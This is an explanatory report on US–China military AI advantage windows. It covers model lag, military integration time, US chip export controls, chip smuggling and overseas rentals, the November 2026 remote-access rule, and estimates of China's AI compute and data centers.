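# How long can the United States or China hold a military AI advantage? Chips, model lag and integration time

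## What is an AI advantage window, and what sets its length?

An AI advantage window is the period in which one military has an AI capability in service and its rival does not. The US and Chinese militaries both want to use frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, for tasks ranging from reading intelligence and planning operations to flying drones. Private companies build these models, and the strongest have come from American companies. Chinese companies have followed with models of similar strength, so any military edge the United States gains from a new model is likely to be temporary.

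The length of an AI advantage window depends on two kinds of delay, model lag and integration time. Model lag is the time between one country reaching a level of model capability and the other reaching the same level. Integration time is the time between a model becoming available and a military using it routinely in real work, and it can differ between the two sides. Model lag depends heavily on how many AI chips each country has, so this report discusses chips first.

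### What AI chips do

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes training as a process in which the developer runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through the network and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks.

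Both jobs require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, most of which don't depend on one another's results. An ordinary processor does them largely in sequence. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend, does many at once, uses less precise numbers to save circuitry, and accesses its memory faster. *AI Chips*, a primer from the Georgetown University research center CSET, estimates that these chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than ordinary processors. Their most expensive component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. HBM is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly.

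Compute is the processing power that such chips supply. A common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the on-paper performance of one Nvidia H100. That chip began shipping in 2022 at about $34,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate that OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million H100e in December 2025. OpenAI owns very little of that hardware and rents the rest from cloud companies. Developers can also rent chips located in other countries, which is called remote access.

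### More compute, better models and more of them

Training a frontier model commonly takes tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* estimates that running one instance takes only a few dozen, and each instance can handle many requests at once. After training a model once, a developer can therefore run as many copies as its chips allow, including the chips used for training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated in 2024 that the training chips could run "millions" of copies. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* uses that number to gauge how much a new model can change on the day it is ready.

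Compute also makes the models themselves better. Researchers have measured regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and model performance. More recently, developers have found that they can also improve performance by letting a model spend extra compute on intermediate steps before it answers. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that this method brings diminishing returns and eventually plateaus, and that models trained with more compute score higher. Developers also need chips for experiments before they train or run a model. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference.

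*Train once, deploy many* puts quality and quantity into one expression:

output ∝ I × T^c

T is the compute used for training, I is the compute available for inference, and c measures how well extra training substitutes for extra inference. If T stays fixed, doubling I doubles the number of copies and the work they do. If T doubles as well, each copy also becomes more productive. With c at about 1, a value Epoch AI gives with substantial uncertainty, total output then rises fourfold. Training and inference compute can substitute for each other only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, and the expression does not account for any difficulty in finding useful work for all the copies.

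A model that thinks for longer about each task leaves less compute for other tasks, which is a problem for anyone short of chips. If a developer gets its gains by using 100 times more inference compute per task, it can at first deploy the new model on only 1% as many tasks, according to Forethought's analysis.

### Why followers catch up

The price of any given level of AI performance keeps falling. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, the paper that gives this example, expresses performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a.

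Followers can then reach the old level of performance for less money (the access effect). At the same time, the biggest spenders get more performance for the same money, so they move on to new capabilities (the performance effect). On this model, the same leaders keep losing their leads in particular capabilities and gaining leads in new ones.

Ideas also spread. Kyle Dotterrer, an Army captain writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for decades, he writes, but states can deny one another enriched uranium, whereas AI laboratories publish detailed methods and the hardware is sold commercially. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt. Others keep their weights private but still lose ground to distillation, which means training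 one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

US export controls require a government license to sell listed goods to listed countries or users. They lengthen the model lag because a developer with fewer and weaker chips needs longer to match a given model. Domestic chip production in China shortens the lag to the extent that Chinese factories can replace what the controls withhold.

A country's total stock of chips is only a rough guide to how far its AI models lag behind. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas argues that China can stay close with far less compute than the United States if it gathers enough in one place for one laboratory to match the largest American training runs. Harithas expects this to get harder if a single frontier model comes to need millions of chips.

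### The window as a sum

Before a military can put a model into service, it has to test the model, connect it to its data and older systems, decide who may use it for what, and change how people work. Sarah Kreps writes in *AI on the Frontline* (2025) that this process has historically been slow. Early laser-guided bombs, for example, worked in Vietnam, but long testing, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine kept such systems in trials and niche roles for years. Kreps thinks AI has moved into combat much faster.

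The delays combine as follows. The formula is this report's own simplification, not an established model.

**window = model lag + rival's integration time − leader's integration time**

To see where it comes from, start a clock on the day the leader's model becomes available. The leader's forces have it in service once their integration time has passed. The rival has to wait out the model lag first and then its own integration time. The window is the gap between the two dates. Here are three invented cases, all with a model lag of 8 months:

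| Leader's integration time | Rival's integration time | Leader in service | Rival in service | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | month 6 | month 14 | 8 months |
| 18 months | 6 months | month 18 | month 14 | −4 months |
| 1 month | 18 months | month 1 | month 26 | 25 months |

When the two militaries integrate the capability equally quickly, the window equals the lag. In the second case, the window is negative because the follower fields the capability first, even though its developers finished eight months later. In the third case, the leader holds its advantage for more than two years. The lag is eight months in every case, so the 29-month difference between the shortest and longest windows comes from integration time.

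A lead in AI models can still produce a military advantage when both sides are slow to absorb AI. If each military takes 36 months, an 8-month model lead still produces an 8-month window, but it opens three years late. The lead disappears when the leader's forces are slower than the rival's by more than the model lag. The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, calls a model lead of a few months effectively meaningless for military purposes because armed forces take years to absorb AI, but that conclusion does not follow from slow absorption alone.

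In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026), computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum raises the related worry that a rival can distill a commercial model before the US military has finished integrating it. This could well happen, but the rival would still have to integrate the model before it had a military capability. Say the lag is 8 months and both militaries take 12 months to integrate a model. Chinese developers have an equal model at month 8, American forces use theirs from month 12, and China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) follows at month 20. The American window would disappear only if distillation cut the lag to zero or the PLA integrated models faster than US forces did. Elbaum proposes giving the military exclusive access before public release, which in the formula means the leader starts integrating earlier.

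The Pentagon has adopted much the same view. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, described cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables" and set a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release. That pace resembles the leader's in the third row, though a model can be on a network on day 30 and in routine use much later.

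### What the sum leaves out

Theft can remove the model lag. If a spy copies the finished weights on the day training ends, the three windows in the table become 0, −12 and 17 months. The thief still needs chips to run the stolen model. *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, defends an untested forecast in which China steals both algorithmic secrets and finished weights but never fully closes the gap because it has less compute.

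A rival may also undermine a capability without matching it, which can end an advantage window months earlier than the formula predicts. The Cipher Brief notes that most military AI systems need a network connection, which an enemy would try to cut early in a war. For Robert Grossman of the University of Chicago (2026), superiority includes degrading or denying the adversary's ability to build and deploy its own models. Clark, Patt and Crone, writing for the Hudson Institute, conclude that the US military cannot keep an enduring edge through technology alone and should invest in the means to adapt quickly.

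The formula also treats a capability as something a military either has or lacks. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official interviewed by The Cipher Brief, thinks that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys faster and has better operational data. Pilz and colleagues explain that this should be true of tasks with a performance ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with better than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so a superior model gains almost nothing there. In direct contests, however, a slight edge may bring an outsized reward. Sorting documents is probably closer to reading digits, while finding a flaw in an enemy's network before the enemy repairs it is probably closer to a direct contest.

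Militaries also integrate AI into some kinds of work sooner than others. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a growing role for AI in decision support and intelligence analysis, and expects wider use in physical autonomous systems, such as drones, to be harder. The same model can therefore open an advantage window for analysts this year and for drone units much later. An article in War on the Rocks argues that competition depends more on how widely a military integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first, and warns that adoption could stay confined to a few enthusiastic offices.

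A single model's window does not determine how long an advantage lasts, because developers release new frontier models every four to six months, by Elbaum's estimate. If a new American model follows every five months in the first row of the table, American forces field their models at months 6, 11, 16 and 21, and the rival fields equals at months 14, 19, 24 and 29. Each window lasts eight months, but the next opens before it closes, so the leader is always one or two models ahead from month 6 onward. In the negative case, the follower's advantage repeats in the same way unless the slower military learns to integrate faster.

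The biggest omission in this definition is scale. If two states field equal models on the same day, the window is zero, even if one has ten times the compute and can therefore run roughly ten times as many AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with little supervision. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes this case by comparing agents to virtual employees, and uses it to explain why export controls restrict a whole economy's use of AI more than they restrict any one model. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a country with much less compute can still gather enough to train one, but it will have fewer chips left for running the model.

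Nobody knows precisely how many agents a stock of chips can support. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* starts from an estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day in 2025. Human thought runs at about 240,000 tokens per working day, which would make GPT-5's output equivalent to that of 80 million workers. Dividing instead by the number of tokens GPT-5 needs to complete a day's worth of human software tasks gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. The combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it covers only tasks that the model can do.

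The ratio between two countries should be more certain than either country's total, since much of that uncertainty applies to both. But raw compute is an imperfect measure of that ratio, because running agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an index of the group's findings, capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. A country with plenty of processors but too little HBM would run fewer agents than its H100e total suggests.

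## What do US chip export controls stop, and what gets past them?

US export controls are meant to limit how much compute China can get. They have ended most open sales of the best American chips to Chinese buyers, but Chinese developers still smuggle chips in and rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that these two routes supplied nearly half of China's AI compute in 2026 (*U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*, Korea JoongAng Daily). In November 2026, the US government moved to close the rental route.

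### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on license applications. It can review applications with a presumption of denial, which is close to a ban, or case by case, which leaves room for approvals, so it can allow or block exports without changing the list of controlled goods. The rules also cover foreign products that depend on American technology, including the chips that Taiwanese factories make for Nvidia.

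BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it does half as many operations a second, so the score stays the same.

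The first rule, of October 7, 2022, covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, an H100 with slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection-speed test and added one for performance per square millimeter, so that sellers couldn't avoid the limit by splitting a powerful processor into small ones. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored only about 2,400, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it useful for inference. The Congressional Research Service lists chips that Nvidia modified for China.

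Limits on finished chips don't stop Chinese companies from making their own, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also controls components and chipmaking machines. In December 2024 it extended the controls to HBM, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on. The machine controls date from 2022, but they have large gaps because allied governments wrote different rules. Japanese and Dutch companies could make some sales that American companies could not, according to Asia Financial's *China Bought $40bn Advanced Chip Tools Despite Curbs*. A House committee found that Chinese firms legally bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022.

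Sellers need a license to export to some buyers whatever the chip's score. BIS keeps a blacklist called the Entity List, which has included Huawei since 2019. In October 2023 it added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, and foundries (which make chips to other companies' designs) have since needed a license to send them finished chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

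### Three reversals in two years

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule, which capped the computing power that most countries could buy. Businesses in those countries could bypass the caps by meeting security and human rights standards. Nvidia objected that the rule would squander America's technological advantage, according to Hindustan Times' *White House unveils new AI chip sale limits amid industry opposition*. On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The administration promised a replacement, which arrived 18 months later, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

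Policy on the H20 changed even faster. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the chip in China, citing the risk that buyers would use it in a Chinese supercomputer, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported. By then, Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Washington lifted the restriction in July. Beijing then restricted imports of the H20.

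The biggest opening came on December 8, 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). It has the same TPP as the H100, but more and faster memory. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

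The January rule came with many conditions. According to a legal summary on Mondaq (2026), the seller had to certify that the total TPP it exported to China and Macau was less than half the total it had shipped to American customers for domestic use. Chinese orders could not delay American ones, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Because the chips passed through the country on their way to China, the US government could collect a 25% tariff on them.

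### Licensed sales: 879,000 approvals and few deliveries

BIS approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Tencent had approval for 150,000 of them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the license records in November 2026. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, China had computing power equal to roughly 2 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, so the approved chips would have increased it by almost half.

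Few of the approved chips arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries in the committee's records are labeled "Approved, not shipped". Reuters found that Nvidia had delivered no H200s by May. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

By the autumn, the main obstacle was in Beijing. The Chinese government was reluctant to let its companies depend more heavily on American technology, and it withheld approval for large-scale imports. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters for CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The known figures shrink at almost every step between an application and a delivery:

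| Step | Chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | 879,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Beijing might allow in total, according to a July 2026 report | fewer than 200,000 |
| Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October 25, 2026, converted to H200s | about 89,000 |
| Reached each of several large internet companies | about 10,000 |

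The conversion from dollars to chips in the fifth row is approximate. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China that quarter of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Dividing by the H200's price of roughly $27,000, which Forkast takes from Reuters, gives about 89,000 chips. But the $2.4 billion may include other Hopper products, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions.

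The public figures also conflict. At $27,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of them as sales, or the two sources may have overstated the stockpile. Deliveries to the mainland were probably in the tens of thousands, and very unlikely to have been close to 879,000.

On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, without giving a reason. The halt changed little at first because China had already refused most deliveries, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown's CSET notes in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). It will matter much more if Beijing decides to let more chips in.

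Chinese companies can also buy weaker American hardware that complies with the export rules. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Given Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200, these orders may not all be delivered.

### Smuggling

Smuggling has almost certainly brought more compute into China than licensed H200 sales have. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s entered China in breach of US controls through the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China, and the upper end would be more than half.

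Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI made two separate estimates of the total. One is based on how many chips are diverted from legitimate supply chains to China, and the other on how many are resold on China's gray market. A smuggled chip normally goes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The researchers compiled diversion cases from indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), and two of them, both still allegations, make up nearly 90% of that. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. In the other, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

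The researchers discounted this total for false reports and for chips that never reached China. They then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, and this step is the largest source of uncertainty. They assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips, with a median of 25%. Each chip in a known case therefore represents four diverted chips at 25%, or ten at 10%. The median estimate is that about 530,000 H100e were diverted.

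Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of gray-market vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 vendors in 2024, and the model uses a range of 38 to 150. Sales per vendor are much less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI also added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports outside this market. The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e and an upper end of 2.3 million. The final estimate combines resale and diversion, with more weight on diversion, for which indictments provide specific quantities.

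The agreement between the two sides is somewhat reassuring, but they are not fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. Comparisons with other estimates have a similar weakness. The newsletter ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000 H100e, starting from a 2024 figure by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank whose work Epoch AI's resale model also draws on.

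The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips provide 22% of China's AI compute in 2026, while Epoch AI puts the share at a third. The estimates differ mostly because the institute counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which it puts at 24% of the total, and Epoch AI does not. Excluding those chips raises the institute's figure to 22/76, or 29%, so the two estimates roughly agree, though they cover different years.

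Changes in US policy affect how profitable smuggling is. During the H20 ban from April to July 2025, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips, according to Financial Times reporting that Epoch AI cites. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, CNA reports. That is over $110,000 per chip, including a share of the rest of the server, compared with about $27,000 for a licensed H200. Chinese buyers evidently want far more chips than smugglers can supply, so smuggling in more could be very profitable.

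### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but until November 2026 they appeared to have an easier option, renting time on them outside China (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). BIS had barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China since October 2023, but the rule did not expressly mention renting. When the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it also dropped restrictions that would have limited such rentals.

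Malaysia became the main hub, where Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented Nvidia chips. Many Chinese laboratories trained models in data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. Companies in China had also built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, but industry insiders told the Journal that these fell far short of what training required.

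The Institute for Progress estimates the rented share at 24%, according to a Journal article in Mint. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts it at roughly 30% in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Neither article explains how Wang arrived at 30%, but my guess is that the denominators may differ again. If the institute left smuggled chips out of its total, its rented share would be 24/78, or 31%.

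Either way, the rented share was about to grow quickly. Before the November rule, the institute projected that Chinese companies would have access to about 1 million H100e abroad at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. That one-year increase of 1.8 million would have been almost three times Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

### The rule of November 16, 2026

BIS issued the new rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. It applies to data centers abroad that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. That is the capacity of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips, so it would exceed the limit. An operator cannot avoid the limit by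 splitting the work between sites, because BIS adds together linked data centers that share workloads.

Small, unconnected rentals below the threshold remain legal. This matters more for inference than for training, since a few dozen chips can run one instance of a finished model. A Chinese company could in principle rent several hundred chips at each of many separate data centers and serve its users from all of them. But this may be difficult, because distributors have told customers that they won't sell Nvidia chips to anyone who rents any amount of computing power to Chinese businesses, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

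An exporter needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center above the threshold. If the data center won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes the exporter knows. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the obligation also falls on whoever holds the chips later, so a Malaysian operator that takes on a large Chinese client needs a license even if it bought the chips years ago. American companies that run data centers abroad are not exempt.

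Operators that already serve such clients have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Otherwise they must drop the clients or face fines, criminal charges or a place on a US blacklist. BIS will decide each application individually, and operators in Southeast Asia expect few approvals.

The commercial exemption covers computing power that a company uses only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that ranks videos or products for users, and it requires the arrangement to be reported to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. But companies like Alibaba and ByteDance run recommendation software and also develop advanced AI models, often with the same kinds of chips, so officials will have to find out what a rented cluster is computing.

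A second part of the rule deals with physical diversion. Sellers now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files monthly reports listing buyers, products and quantities, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also makes it harder for foundries to treat an advanced chip as exempt when its designer is Chinese.

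The new rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House passed that bill, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but it has not become law. BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule covered many of these rentals all along. WilmerHale questions whether the agency has the authority for everything in the new rule, and a company challenging the rule could cite many of BIS's own past statements.

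In a November 17 statement summarized by the state-run Global Times, China's Ministry of Commerce condemned the measures as an abuse of export controls. It said they interfere with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and disrupt semiconductor supply chains, and it threatened countermeasures without naming any.

The complaint about other countries has some merit. A Malaysian company that rents out chips in Malaysia sends no hardware to China, and until recently BIS itself treated such rentals as outside its rules. The United States replies that the Chinese customer still gets the computing power that the ban on chip sales is meant to deny. China's appeal to normal trade is less convincing, because its government was itself holding up 600,000 licensed chips in Hong Kong.

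### First effects and enforcement

Chinese companies reacted within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned on November 18 that the company might need longer to develop a future generation of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said on an earnings call. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for data centers.

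Zhipu, another leading developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to a Reuters report in Korea JoongAng Daily. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, abandoned a $150 million deal to lease data center capacity in Indonesia. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would have served ByteDance.

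The abandoned lease and the paused loan are the best evidence so far, because they involve capacity that Chinese developers may now never get. The delays to models are harder to attribute to the rule, because existing rentals can continue until February and Chinese developers were short of chips well before it. Moonshot had suspended new subscriptions in July and limited usage in October. Engineers at Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because of these shortages.

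Other companies will soon rent the chips that Chinese companies give up. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027. Each rented chip that moves from a Chinese developer to an American one widens the compute gap by twice its capacity, because that capacity is subtracted from one side and added to the other. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to be renting 1 million H100e at the end of 2026. If American developers took over all of it, the gap would grow by 2 million H100e.

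How much of this happens depends on enforcement. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told the Journal that the rule would change a good deal even if enforced half-heartedly. BIS had only eight export-control officers stationed abroad in 2025, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia. According to Mint, the total should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress provides the money.

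Inspections don't always work. In December 2025 an officer visited a Southeast Asian warehouse to check on a company's Nvidia servers. According to the indictment, the company had already sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China, and it showed the officer dummy servers with stickers from the real ones. Investigations can also be slow to have any effect. The Korea Times reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but Nvidia didn't put the company on its no-sell list until June 2025.

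The administration's commitment is also uncertain. It approved the H200 sales less than a year before it issued the November rule. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Trump then helped reinstate Huang, who had lobbied for more chip sales to China. Because BIS reviews licenses case by case, officials could weaken the rule without changing its text by approving them generously.

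Chinese companies are looking for ways around the rule. Some are exploring access to data centers in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China, although insiders told the Journal that these companies would struggle to find clusters large enough for training. Industry officials also expect some smaller operators in Southeast Asia, whose only customers are Chinese, to stop operating openly and smuggle their chips into China. The rule would then have moved those chips out of data centers that American officials can ask to inspect.

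## How much AI compute does China have, and how much can it make?

Data centers in China hold roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. China's share of new production is smaller. Epoch AI's study *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is memory, which Chinese factories can't yet make well enough or in large enough quantities.

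### Why the totals differ

Published estimates of the US lead over China in AI compute range from three to one to seven to one, mostly because they count different things. The seven-to-one figure comes from customs records and production data. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's research index, *Geopolitics of AI*. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so a chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia counts toward Malaysia.

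ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is:

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
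| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk compares this with a world total of 20 million H100e, which gives China 14%. Without the rented chips, China would have 1.8 million H100e, or 9%, close to Epoch AI's 10%. The two counts agree about the chips inside China, but ChinaTalk took many of its figures for purchases and Huawei's production from Epoch AI. A second ChinaTalk article estimated the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk is still confident of its number only to within an order of magnitude. The November rule threatens the rented chips, which make up more than a third of China's total.

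The three-to-one figure comes from counting chips. CSIS projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, excluding smuggled and rented ones. This method counts weak and strong chips equally, and China has more of the weak ones. CSIS expected about 1.9 million of China's chips to be H20s and a similar export model, and an H20 has only about 15% of an H100's processing performance. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, China's 4.6 million chips equal between 1.2 million and 2.5 million H100e, depending on the mix.

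Totals in H100e don't account for memory speed. The 1.5 million H20s that China bought add only 224,000 H100e, although the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for inference, according to ChinaTalk. H100e is therefore a better guide to how large a model China can train than to how many copies it can run.

Chinese officials use another unit, the petaflop, which is a thousand trillion operations a second. Inner Mongolia had 315,000 petaflops in May 2026, about one-seventh of China's total, according to the state-run China Daily. That implies a national total of about 2.2 million petaflops. An H100 can do about one petaflop on 16-bit numbers and two on 8-bit numbers, so the total could equal about 2.2 million H100e if officials count 16-bit operations, or 1.1 million if they count 8-bit ones. Both figures are plausible given the independent estimates.

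### Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers

Inner Mongolia is also where outsiders have the best view of individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger holds 81,000 H100e, draws 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 holds about 1.2 million H100e, nearly two-thirds of ChinaTalk's count for all of China.

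The estimate for Horinger comes largely from satellite images. Epoch AI's researchers treat a building as operational once its structure is complete and the images show signs of spinning fans on its cooling towers. They estimate the building's power from its cooling equipment, then its compute from that power and the chips it probably uses. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025 with 19,000 H100e. Two more had opened by August 2026. Epoch AI expects another to open in late December and the total to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

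American sites have grown much faster. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it stood at 80,000 H100e. Horinger reached that size two years later.

China has at least one larger site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a campus elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, possibly owned by ByteDance, that reached 123,000 H100e in December 2025. The largest American site had passed 100,000 in September 2024, so this campus was a little over a year behind. Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027.

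Both sites appear to run on Huawei's Ascend 910 series chips, which the company designed in China but built with many foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C showed processors from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, and memory from South Korea. China's future compute depends on whether Chinese factories can make substitutes for those parts.

### Chip design

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies, and the logic dies do the arithmetic. Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimeters each, compared with two of about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller to waste less silicon. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and Huawei now relies mainly on the Chinese foundry SMIC, whose manufacturing is less mature than TSMC's.

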